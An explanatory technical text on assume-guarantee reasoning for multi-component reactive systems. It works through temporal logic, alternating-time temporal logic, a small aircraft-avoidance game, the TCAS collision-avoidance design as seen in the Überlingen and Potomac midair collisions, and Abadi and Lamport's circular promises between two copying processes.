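# Assume-guarantee reasoning for multi-agent reactive systems: when one component's safety depends on the cooperation of others

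## Reactive systems, hostile environments and promises between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system of several interacting parts behaves correctly. The engineer proves that each part behaves correctly as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions, then checks that the parts meet those conditions for one another. Computer scientists developed the method between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s for programs that run concurrently and share memory or exchange messages. Researchers now also apply it to circuits and vehicles.

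Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, but checking the components one at a time involves only a hundred. However, as Capucci and Myers (2026) note in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a component rarely meets its specification unconditionally. Whether it behaves well depends on what the systems connected to it do.

### A lift and its doors

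A *reactive system* runs without a fixed end and keeps responding to inputs from its surroundings, whereas many other programs take an input, compute an answer and stop. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) count operating systems and industrial plant controllers as reactive. They also include every program with several parts running at once, whatever its purpose, because one can only study each part through its interaction with the others.

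A lift, for example, might have two separately controlled parts, or *components*: a drive, which moves and stops the car, and a door unit, which opens and shuts the doors. The *environment* is everything the designers do not control, which here means the passengers who press buttons and stand in the doorway. A state of the lift records where the car is at one moment, whether it is moving, whether the doors are open and which calls are waiting. A *trace* is the infinite sequence of states that one run produces. If a run halts, the convention is to repeat its last state for ever. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

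This definition applies to each run separately, which excludes some reasonable-sounding requirements. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of response times. A specification can require an average below one millisecond within every run of at least 10,000 requests, but not an average taken over all possible runs.

To write properties down, computer scientists use temporal logic, which Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed as a tool for reasoning about programs. It adds a few signs to ordinary logic, and three of them are enough for now. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, define them by position in a trace:

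- ○p ("next p") is true at a position if p is true at the following one.
- □p ("always p") is true at a position if p is true there and at every later position.
- ◇p ("eventually p") is true at a position if p is true there or at some later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. So □(moving → shut) means that the car never moves with its doors open, and □(call → ◇served) means that the lift eventually answers every call. The formula □◇p combines the two operators and means that at every point p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often.

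### Safety and liveness

The two lift formulas express different kinds of property. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Both terms come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which borrowed them from Petri nets, an older formalism for concurrent processes in which they have different meanings.

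Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the exact definitions in use today. Write σ for a trace, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

and P is a liveness property if

for every α there is some β with αβ ∈ P.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. For example, once the car has moved with its doors open, the run is unsafe. A liveness violation has no such moment. A passenger who has waited an hour cannot prove that □(call → ◇served) has failed, since the car may still come. Adding a deadline of two minutes from the call turns the requirement into a safety property, because a failure can be observed once the two minutes have passed.

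Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The doors stay shut until the car rests at a floor, and the car does get to a floor" has a safety half and a liveness half. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that are in P̄ but not in P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite α would have all its continuations in P̄ and none in P. Deleting those continuations from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

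Safety and liveness require different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that measures the distance to the good event, such as the number of stops left before the car reaches the caller, and shows that it keeps shrinking.

Specifications also need more than safety requirements, because a system can often satisfy those by doing nothing. Manna and Pnueli's example is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never execute a certain section of a program at the same time. An algorithm that never lets either process enter that section meets this requirement. Likewise, a lift can be safe by staying at the ground floor with its doors shut.

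### The environment as adversary

A trace records what happened but not which agent did it, which is a serious omission for a system with an environment. Abadi and Lamport describe a clock circuit that advances its value and waits for an acknowledgement, and an "anti-clock" that sends acknowledgements and waits for the value to advance. These are different devices, but they display the same sequence of states. Abadi and Lamport therefore assign an agent to every step and divide the agents into system and environment.

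An infinite game defines what it means for a design to be correct *whatever the environment does*. The environment picks the initial state, and then the two sides take turns extending the trace. The environment can add any finite number of steps per turn, and the system can add one or none. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A specification is *realisable* if the system has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing its steps that succeeds against every possible play of the environment. The restriction to finitely many steps per turn is a *fairness* condition, which guarantees that no component waits for its turn for ever. Without it, the environment could, by never finishing its move, defeat any system that must accomplish something.

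The game treats passengers as an opponent for the purpose of calculation, without assuming that they want the lift to fail. A winning strategy has a response to every sequence of steps passengers could take, so the engineer needs no statistics about passengers and no theory of their motives. This reasoning is sound only if the model includes every step the real environment can take, and it is easy to leave some out. Abadi and Lamport point out that a keyboard specification that treats typing a character as a single action omits the ordinary case of a user who presses a second key before releasing the first.

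A lift's drive and door unit, under common control, can keep □(moving → shut) whatever passengers do, by starting the car only when the doors are shut and holding them shut until it stops. They cannot guarantee □(call → ◇served), because a passenger may stand in the doorway forever. Nearly every system has a similar limitation. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA* that a sufficiently hostile environment will defeat any design; their example is a circuit whose input wire carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. The lift's designers must therefore assume something about passengers. Let "free" be true whenever the doorway has been clear for as long as the doors take to shut. Then □◇free is a modest assumption that makes the liveness property, □(call → ◇served), achievable.

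An assumption about the environment limits what the designer promises but does not constrain the environment itself. In Abadi and Lamport's keyboard example, the designer may assume that users press one key at a time, but the system cannot stop them from pressing two. No system can implement a specification that *requires* the environment to behave well.

So far the environment has been people outside the design. Treating the environment as an adversary is much harder to defend for a single component, because its environment includes the other components. The door unit, for example, is part of the drive's environment. If the door unit is an adversary, it may open the doors at any moment, including between floors, so the only safe drive is one that never starts the car. That analysis is correct for a hostile door unit but doesn't help us judge the lift, because someone designed the door unit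 too and had no reason to make it open the doors between floors.

Treating the door unit as an extension of the drive would also be a mistake, because its own task of letting people in and out conflicts with the drive's. Doors that wait for every latecomer delay every other call. If different firms build the two units, the drive's designers may not know how long the doors will stay open, and may come to rely on behaviour that nobody has promised. They need to model the door unit as something between a worst-case opponent and a fully cooperative partner.

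### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a written undertaking. The designers give each component an *assumption*, which is what it relies on from its surroundings, and a *guarantee*, which is what it delivers as long as it gets that. The pair is the component's *contract*. For the lift, two short undertakings are enough:

- the door unit never opens the doors of a moving car: □(moving ∧ shut → ○shut);
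- the drive never starts the car while the doors are open: □(resting ∧ open → ○resting).

Suppose the car begins at rest with its doors shut, and only one unit acts at a time. From this state, a single step can start the car or open the doors, but not both. When the car is moving with its doors shut, the door unit's guarantee keeps them shut. When the car is at rest with its doors open, the drive's guarantee keeps it still. No step leads to a moving car with open doors, so □(moving → shut) holds. This argument depends on the units acting one at a time. If both could act at once, the drive might start the car just as the doors opened, without either unit violating its guarantee, and the designers would have to add a lock that only one unit can hold at a time.

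Now look at the drive alone. Its designers cannot promise □(moving → shut) outright, because the doors are not theirs to control. They can promise it on the assumption that the door unit keeps its undertaking. With E for the assumption and M for the guarantee, the obvious way to write this is

E ⇒ M,

The specification "assumption implies guarantee" contains every trace that satisfies the guarantee M and every trace that violates the assumption E. If the elevator doors open between floors, E is violated, and the drive meets its specification whatever it does.

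The proof for the whole system then has two parts. Each component must meet its own conditional specification, and each component's assumption must follow from the other components' guarantees and the designers' assumptions about the outside world. For safety, Capucci and Myers reduce the first part to two checks on a component's states, which can be done without examining the inside of any other component. From any safe state, every input that meets the assumption must lead to another safe state, and in every safe state, the visible output must meet the guarantee.

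Programs that share memory also need promises between components, though the right promise can be less obvious. *Specifying and Reasoning About Shared-Variable Concurrency* (Hayes, Jones and Meinicke, 2023) uses the example of the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers by removing multiples from the set of numbers from 2 to N. Many threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) remove numbers at once. The removal of a number i therefore can't be specified as "afterwards the set is what it was before, minus i", because other threads may have removed numbers too. The weaker "afterwards i is not in the set" allows for this, but an operation that emptied the whole set would also satisfy it. To rule that out, each removal has a contract. It relies on other threads never adding a number, and guarantees that its own steps add nothing and remove nothing except i. Every thread's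 guarantee implies what the others rely on, so the contracts are compatible.

However, the examples of the two copying processes and the task scheduler show where the formula E ⇒ M fails. Abadi and Lamport later replaced it with a stronger condition in *Conjoining Specifications*.

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier one. In the mid-1970s Susan Owicki and David Gries, at Cornell, proved each process of a finished program correct as if it ran alone, then showed that no step of one process invalidated the proof of another. Lamport arrived at much the same ideas independently. Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) argues that this method tests for interference last, when a failure may expose a mistaken assumption on which much of the work already rests. Jones had treated interference from parallel tasks in a 1981 monograph, *Development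 Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*. The 1983 paper put it into the specification from the outset, as a *rely-condition* that developers may count on and a *guarantee-condition* that limits the interference their own program may cause. Also in 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy gave a similar rule for safety properties of processes that communicate by messages. Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) brought the idea into temporal logic, moving from proofs about a whole program to proofs about its modules. Abadi and Lamport credit Pnueli with the first such specifications in temporal logic, while Jonsson and Tsay credit Howard Barringer and Ruurd Kuiper, whose 1983 report Pnueli cites. More recently, *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) extended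 Jones's version with computer-checked rules.

In the lift example, a mechanical lock could ensure that the door unit keeps its promise, but few components that others rely on have such a dependable safeguard. Some are separate programs that nobody has verified, and others have goals that only partly agree with those of the component relying on them. For each of the eight cases that follow, we therefore need to ask who the adversary is, what each component assumes about the others, and what makes that assumption true.

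## Two aircraft on a collision course: a goal that can be enforced only jointly

Two aircraft are converging at the same height, and their crews have about half a minute to climb or descend. Each crew controls only its own aircraft. Climbing keeps the aircraft a safe distance apart if the other crew descends, but if both crews climb, they may collide. In the terms used for the lift, the aircraft are the components, the wind belongs to the environment, and staying apart is a safety property. These terms leave open how each aircraft should treat the other.

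### A game with two steps left

Let h be the height of aircraft 1 minus the height of aircraft 2, in some fixed unit. Two steps remain before closest approach. In each step, each aircraft climbs 1, stays level or descends 1, and the wind adds −1, 0 or +1 to h. All these moves happen at once. A climb by aircraft 1 or a descent by aircraft 2 raises h by 1. The aircraft are safe if |h| is at least 2 at closest approach. The wind is an adversary that represents everything the crews do not control, including gusts and altimeter errors.

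Such a game is solved backward from the end. With no steps left, there are no choices to make, so the safe positions are those with |h| ≥ 2.

Suppose the crews act together and one step is left. If h is positive or zero, their best move is for aircraft 1 to climb and aircraft 2 to descend. This adds 2 to h, and the wind can reduce that gain by 1, so they are certain to reach 2 if h was at least 1. By symmetry, they can also win from −1 or below. They cannot guarantee a win from h = 0. With two steps left, they only have to reach |h| ≥ 1, and the same manoeuvre does that even from h = 0, so they can win from every position.

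Suppose aircraft 1 acts alone and treats aircraft 2 as an opponent. If aircraft 1 climbs, aircraft 2 can climb too and cancel the gain, while the wind reduces the separation by 1. Aircraft 1 therefore loses at least one unit of separation per step, whatever it does. To finish with a separation of 2, it needs 3 with one step left and 4 with two steps left.

With n steps left, two cooperating aircraft need a separation of 2 − n, or none once n reaches 2, while a single aircraft that must assume the worst of its partner needs 2 + n. An earlier warning therefore helps the cooperating pair but harms the single aircraft, because a hostile partner has longer to chase it.

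### What the other aircraft has to promise

In practice, aircraft 2 is controlled independently of aircraft 1 but is not hostile to it, as with the lift's door unit. Aircraft 1 therefore needs an assumption about aircraft 2 that is strong enough to give it a winning strategy and weak enough to be believable.

The assumption "aircraft 2 descends" is sufficient from h = 0. If aircraft 1 climbs, the two moves together add 2 to h at each step and the wind removes at most 1, so h is at least 2 after two steps. The weaker assumption "aircraft 2 does not climb" is not sufficient. It rules out the one move that cancels aircraft 1's climb, but it allows aircraft 2 to stay level. The wind can then cancel the climb by itself, and h may still be 0 at the end. Aircraft 1 cannot fix this by descending instead, because aircraft 2 may descend as well.

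The following table gives the positions from which each arrangement guarantees safety.

| Who acts, and on what assumption | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft together | h ≤ −2 or h ≥ 2 | h ≤ −1 or h ≥ 1 | every h |
| Aircraft 1 alone | h ≤ −2 or h ≥ 2 | h ≤ −3 or h ≥ 3 | h ≤ −4 or h ≥ 4 |
| Aircraft 1, if aircraft 2 descends | h ≤ −2 or h ≥ 2 | h ≤ −3 or h ≥ 1 | h ≤ −4 or h ≥ 0 |
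| Aircraft 1, if aircraft 2 does not climb | h ≤ −2 or h ≥ 2 | h ≤ −3 or h ≥ 2 | h ≤ −4 or h ≥ 2 |

Even the strong assumption fails from h = −1. Aircraft 1 starts slightly below aircraft 2, so if aircraft 2 descends, aircraft 1 has to climb through its path. The useful promise here is that aircraft 2 climbs. So aircraft 2's promise has to depend on the positions of the aircraft when the encounter begins, and a fixed promise such as "I always descend" is not enough.

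From h = 0 the contracts fit together. Aircraft 1 relies on a descent and guarantees a climb, and aircraft 2 relies on a climb and guarantees a descent. Neither has to see the other move before it starts, so no crew is waiting for the other to go first. (Promises that bind only as long as the partner keeps its own need more care, and the next case is about them.)

### Strategies and coalitions

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gave a general notation for such questions. Its model, a *concurrent game structure*, has a finite set of players, a finite set of states, a list of the basic propositions true in each state, a finite set of moves for each player in each state, and a transition function. In each state, the function gives the next state for every combination of moves, one per player.

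The aircraft game fits this model with three players: the two aircraft and the wind. Starting at h = 0 with two steps left, it has 21 states: the start, seven positions one step later and thirteen at closest approach. The players have 27 combinations of moves in each of the first eight states. They have no choice in the thirteen final states, each of which repeats for ever, so there are 229 transitions. Safe is true everywhere except in the final states with |h| ≤ 1, and the requirement is □Safe.

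A *strategy* for a player is a function from the finite sequence of states seen so far to one of that player's available moves. A *coalition* C is any set of players. Once each member of C has a strategy, some runs remain possible, depending on what the players outside C do. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩□Safe

is true in a state if there is a set of strategies, one for each member of C, such that every run still possible from that state satisfies □Safe. Other temporal operators can replace □ in the same place. The resulting language is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL.

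At h = 0 with two steps left, the table above becomes

¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩□Safe ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩□Safe ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□Safe.

Laroussinie, in a survey of logics for games, uses a formula of the same shape to describe a state that two players can reach together but neither can reach alone. A coalition can always enforce whatever any of its members can enforce, since the other members may play as they like, but it may also be able to enforce goals that no member can enforce alone. Here, the pair's winning region is larger than the union of the two individual regions, because an aircraft acting alone must allow for any move its partner might make.

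Older temporal logics can express only the two extreme cases. With an empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every run. With all the players in the coalition, including the wind, the formula means that φ holds on some run. At h = 0 with one step left, some run is safe because a favorable wind could widen the gap to 3, but the aircraft cannot enforce safety.

Alur and colleagues' own example is a train at a level crossing. The train may ask to enter, a controller may grant, refuse or postpone the request, and a train with a grant may still stay out. Together, the train and the controller can get the train into the crossing, but neither can do it alone, because the controller may refuse for ever and cannot force the train to enter. Eigner points out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a short introduction to the subject, that the older logics can express that the train might stay out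 for ever, but not whether the train, the controller or a fault in the system would be keeping it out.

The distinction matters for building systems from parts. If a component can reach a goal whatever its surroundings do, it can still reach the goal when connected to other components. Alur and colleagues note that if the goal is merely possible for the component, nothing follows about the larger system. A joint goal lies in between, because the partners can still reach it after other components are added, but not if they lose a partner.

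The definition also lets every member of the coalition see the whole state. Members who see only part of it can enforce less, as the later example of voting under coercion will show.

### Computing the winning region

The backward calculation for the aircraft works for any finite game structure. Its basic operation is the *controllable predecessor*. For a coalition C and a set of states X, Pre(C, X) contains the states in which the members of C have a combined move that leads into X whatever the other players do. To find where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□Safe is true, compute

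X₀ = Safe, Xᵢ₊₁ = Safe ∩ Pre(C, Xᵢ),

and stop when the set no longer changes. It can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so it must stop.

For the two aircraft together, X₀ leaves out the three final states with |h| ≤ 1. The first pass removes the state h = 0 with one step left, and the second removes nothing, so the starting state remains. For aircraft 1 alone, the first pass removes the five states with |h| ≤ 2 and one step left, and the second removes the starting state.

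The surviving set is the winning region. Every state in it is safe and offers the coalition a combined move that stays in the set whatever the other players do, so the coalition can remain safe forever. These moves depend only on the current state, so the strategy needs no memory. From any safe state that the procedure removed, the other players can answer each combined move with a reply that leads to a state removed earlier. Repeating such replies eventually leads to an unsafe state, so no coalition strategy from a removed state is safe against every reply.

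Alur and colleagues' algorithm runs in time proportional to m·ℓ for a structure with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ. It first rewrites the game so that the coalition chooses its combined move and the opponents then respond. The result is a two-player game of about the same size, which a known method solves in linear time.

Linear time can still be long, because the table of transitions has one entry for every combination of moves in every state. Ten aircraft with three moves each produce 59,049 combinations per state, not counting the wind. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description. A more compact encoding of the table does not remove the difficulty, since Laroussinie reports that checking ATL formulas then moves to a complexity class thought to be considerably harder. For ATL*, an extension in which the coalition's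 goal may be any temporal formula, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### When a coalition fails

Suppose the calculation shows that a coalition cannot enforce its goal. It is tempting to conclude that its opponents can prevent it.

In a *turn-based* game this is correct. Only one player has a choice in each state, and for any goal of the kind considered here, either the coalition can enforce it or the remaining players can enforce its opposite. In the crossing example, the train alone cannot ensure that it gets in, so the controller has a strategy for keeping it out.

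With simultaneous moves the conclusion may be false. Laroussinie's example is rock-paper-scissors, where neither player has a strategy that is sure to win the next round or one that is sure not to lose it. The aircraft game has a similar state when h = 0 with one step left. The pair cannot guarantee safety there. If aircraft 1 climbs and aircraft 2 descends, a wind of −1 leaves h at 1. The wind cannot guarantee a near miss either. If it blows −1 and the aircraft choose the opposite manoeuvre, h ends at −3, and if it does not blow, either manoeuvre opens a gap of 2.

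From this state, the wind can always force a collision if it is chosen after the crews' manoeuvre, but the crews can always avoid one if they see the wind before choosing. If neither side sees the other's choice, the crews can toss one shared coin to choose between the two manoeuvres. This keeps them safe with probability at least one half, and no plan does better against a wind that is +1 or −1 at random. ATL excludes such strategies because an unlucky toss would break the guarantee.

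A coalition fails when no strategy of its members is certain to work. When moves are simultaneous, this does not settle whether the opponents have a winning strategy, which must be calculated separately. In this example, when aircraft 1 fails alone, aircraft 2 and the wind can force a near miss. With one step left and |h| ≤ 2, they choose moves that together change h by −h, and aircraft 1 can shift the result by only 1 in either direction.

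### Two good plans

From h = 0 with two steps left, the two aircraft have nine combined first moves. Exactly two of these keep the pair in its winning region, and in both, one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Either plan works if both crews follow it to the end.

Now suppose aircraft 1 follows one plan and aircraft 2 the other. Then both climb or both descend, so their moves cancel and h at closest approach is the sum of two gusts. Changing plans after the first step has the same effect, because the second manoeuvre undoes the first.

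The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□Safe does not touch this problem. It is true if a suitable pair of strategies exists, and the definition treats the members of a coalition as though one mind had picked both. Two crews who know that the formula is true, and who are equally anxious to survive, may still collide. They also need a way to pick the same plan. (The case of the task scheduler will look at rules that need no agreed plan.)

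The obvious convention is that the higher aircraft climbs and the lower one descends. This settles every encounter except when both are at the same height, which is the most dangerous starting position. Altimeter error makes the problem worse, because at nearly equal heights each crew may read its own aircraft as the higher one. A tie-break must use information that both crews are sure to read the same way.

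With more than two partners, even the number of players may be unknown. Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) study games in which the environment secretly fixes the number of agents. Before play, the agents must agree on a strategy for each possible participant, and during play they see only which positions the game passes through. In one example, the route depends on whether the number of agents is odd or even. At a later position, all agents must play one action if the number is even and another if it is odd, so they win by remembering the route. Deciding whether a safe joint plan exists takes at most exponential space, and the plan may need memory exponentially larger than the game.

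### How TCAS chooses a plan

Airliners choose between the two plans using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The international term for such systems is ACAS. The most detailed public account of how TCAS works and how it can fail is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU.

A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing, height and vertical speed. Once a second it recalculates the time to closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a *traffic advisory* when 48 seconds remain and separation looks insufficient. This warns the pilots but calls for no manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction to climb or descend, never to turn, with a matching display on the vertical speed indicator.

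If both aircraft carry the equipment, the units coordinate through their transponders so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". They give priority to plans in which the aircraft do not cross each other's height. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the unit in the aircraft with the higher transponder address has to reverse its choice. The address has no bearing on which plan is better, but it is a fixed number assigned to each aircraft, so both units get the same result when they compare addresses.

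The rest depends on the pilots, whom the designers expect to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If a later advisory strengthens the first to 2,500 feet per minute, the crew has 2.5 seconds to respond. Each aircraft's contract therefore assumes that the other crew will follow the advisories from its own unit, which no electronics can guarantee.

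### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at right angles over Lake Constance. Both were at 36,000 feet, with a height difference of about 50 feet, so h was almost exactly 0. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both TCAS units issued a traffic advisory at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later the controller, who had just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The message lasted almost eight seconds. At 21:34:56, as it ended and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward, the units issued resolution advisories, with "descend" for the Boeing, which had been flying a little lower, and "climb" for the Tupolev.

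The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official function on that flight, remarked that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its unit's advisory to descend faster, which reduced the height difference further. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

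Three plans were available that night, each consistent in itself. TCAS had selected a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level, which would have preserved the required separation if he had given the instruction about a minute earlier. Russia's national rules of the air contained a third plan. Under them, a pilot who sees converging traffic at the same height on the left descends, and one who sees it on the right climbs. That would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up. BFU does not suggest that the crew was applying the Russian rule, but the three plans show how easily partners with the same goal can differ on how to reach it. The Tupolev followed the controller's plan and the Boeing followed the TCAS plan, so both descended. BFU comments that after the Tupolev's crew began to descend against the advisory,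 chance decided the outcome.

The version of TCAS on board could reverse both advisories mid-encounter if an aircraft moved the wrong way. Its designers had restricted reversals because repeated ones would destroy the crews' trust in the system. One condition was that the height difference must already exceed 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS issued no reversal. The next version, TCAS 7.1, changed the logic for this situation.

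The controller could not correct the mistake because he did not know about it, and no automatic link reported advisories to the ground. The Boeing's crew announced their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, after waiting for a free frequency, and by then the controller had turned to another aircraft at a neighbouring workstation. He was working alone, the telephone lines were out of order, and part of the radar system's conflict warning was switched off for maintenance.

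The BFU named the late instruction and the descent against the advisory as the two immediate causes. The systemic causes it identified included staffing in Zurich, where management had for years tolerated having only one controller at work on quiet nights. They also included the rules about TCAS, which the BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The crew had received TCAS instruction but no simulator practice, because the airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS.

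In terms of the game, nobody had settled which plan took precedence when two arrived together. BFU concluded that the design is compatible with only one procedure, in which the crew follows the advisory at once and tells the controller afterwards. It recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization make this binding even where a controller has instructed otherwise. The other aircraft's safety has been calculated on the assumption that the pilot will follow the advisory, although a pilot with good eyesight and judgement may have sound reasons to depart from it, as the older rules recognised.

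### What the proofs assume about pilots

Formal analyses of collision avoidance make the same assumption. *High-Level Modeling and Analysis of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch, 2000) models aircraft, pilots and TCAS units as interacting automata and derives conditions, including pilot compliance, under which the aircraft end up far enough apart in height.

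*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) studies ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The designers of ACAS X compute its advice in advance by working backwards from closest approach, much as in the game above, but they use probabilities for the behaviour of pilots and aircraft instead of the worst case. Jeannin and colleagues worked out the positions from which a given advisory is safe and checked the proof by computer. They then found some positions where the version of ACAS X under development gave advice that their theorem did not support. In their model, the pilot may react late but then follows the advisory, and the other aircraft does not manoeuvre.

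Under that last assumption, the other aircraft neither opposes nor cooperates. In the small game, this corresponds to aircraft 2 staying level throughout. Aircraft 1's climb then just offsets the wind, so aircraft 1 wins only from |h| ≥ 2, however many steps remain.

The assumption about pilots was false at Überlingen, so the collision does not refute these theorems. Their practical value depends on how often real crews comply, which a proof cannot establish but training and clear rules can at least influence.

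### The Potomac, 29 January 2025

A guarantee can also fail to apply because its own terms exclude the situation. On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). According to an NTSB (2026) statement on its final report, the helicopter was following a published route south along the river at low altitude, and the jet was approaching from the south after a controller had asked its crew whether they could accept a different runway.

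The jet had a working TCAS. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, reports that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory, which would have told them how to avoid the other aircraft. TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in a descending aircraft and below 1,100 feet in a climbing one, and the jet was already lower than that. Pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

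The limits were a deliberate compromise, intended to reduce nuisance alerts near airports. The Tupolev's manual already contained the same two figures in 2002. The small game illustrates another reason for caution near the ground. If neither aircraft has room to descend, the pair can open the gap by only 1 per step, which the wind can cancel. The aircraft then win only from |h| ≥ 2, which is no better than when one aircraft manoeuvres and the other stays level.

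With the advisories off, the separation of the two aircraft depended instead on pilots seeing each other and keeping clear. The NTSB lists the airport's extensive use of this practice among the safety issues, along with the limits of human sight, including through night vision goggles. It also found, in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, that neither aircraft had collision avoidance equipment that could give effective alerts at such a low altitude.

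The investigators simulated the encounter with newer equipment. With ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, the jet's crew would have received the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits for resolution advisories as TCAS. When the investigators lowered these limits to 300 feet, Wagner reports, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. Equipping only the helicopter, with a rotorcraft version still under development, cut the risk by more than half, with the jet's TCAS and its limits unchanged. These figures come from simulations of one accident and do not account for the extra nuisance alerts that lower limits might cause at a busy airport, which the limits were meant to prevent.

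## Two processes that copy each other's value: when circular promises are sound

TCAS gives each crew a fixed manoeuvre to fly regardless of what the other crew does. Many pairs of components cannot promise that much, because each component can keep its promise only while the other keeps its own.

Abadi and Lamport reduce the problem to two processes that share the variables c and d, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Nothing else writes to either variable.

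For the process that writes c, the process that writes d is the environment. A hostile environment could set d to 1, and the next copy would set c to 1. So the writer of c cannot promise that c stays 0, but it can promise that c stays 0 provided d does. The writer of d can make the matching promise. Together the promises suggest that both values stay 0 forever, but each depends on the other, which looks like assuming the conclusion.

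### Looking for the first breach

For these two programs the conclusion is true, and we can prove it by induction on the number of steps. Both values are 0 at the start. Suppose they are both 0 after k steps. In the next step one process copies a 0, or both do, so both values are still 0 after k + 1 steps. Hence □(c = 0 ∧ d = 0) holds.

The argument uses only the two promises, not the program text. If a value changes in some run, there is a first step where that happens. Both values were 0 until then, so each process's assumption held, and any process that changed its value in that step broke its promise. Therefore, if both processes keep their promises, neither value ever changes. The circular reasoning is sound because each promise about the next step relies only on the steps before it.

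Suppose instead that the writer of c promises that c eventually becomes 1 and stays there if d does, and the writer of d promises the same for d if c does. (Without "stays there", d could change to 1 and back between two copies, and c would never change.) The same two programs keep these promises as long as each keeps getting its turn, because once d settles at 1, the next copy sets c to 1 for good. But when the programs run together, both values stay at 0 forever, even though both promises hold.

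The earlier argument fails because it relies on there being a first breach. A process that has not yet set its value to 1 may still do so later, so neither process breaks its promise at any particular step. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". Two programs that each wait for the other's message before sending their own are stuck for the same reason.

### One step longer

So far "provided that" has had its everyday meaning. The obvious way to formalise it is the formula from the lift, E ⇒ M, which for the writer of c reads

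□(d = 0) ⇒ □(c = 0).

This formula is about the run as a whole and ignores the order of events. Suppose c becomes 1 at the fifth step and d at the ninth. The assumption □(d = 0) is false of this run, so the implication is true, even though the writer of c broke its promise four steps before d changed. The matching implication for the writer of d is also true. Both specifications hold, but □(c = 0 ∧ d = 0) does not. Circular reasoning with plain implication fails even for safety properties.

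No real process could make use of this loophole. To break its promise first and still satisfy E ⇒ M, a component would have to know that its environment was going to break the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport conclude that designers can replace E ⇒ M with a stronger formula without ruling out any implementation. (A component that can itself *make* the assumption false is a separate problem, which the task scheduler will raise.)

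The stronger formula requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. Write it E ⊳ M. It is true of a run if

- E ⇒ M is true of the run, and
- for every n ≥ 0, if the first n states are consistent with E, then the first n + 1 states are consistent with M.

A finite sequence of states is consistent with a property if some infinite continuation satisfies it. The case n = 0 means that the guarantee must hold in the initial state whatever the environment does. The run with breaches at steps five and nine violates □(d = 0) ⊳ □(c = 0), because d was still 0 when c changed.

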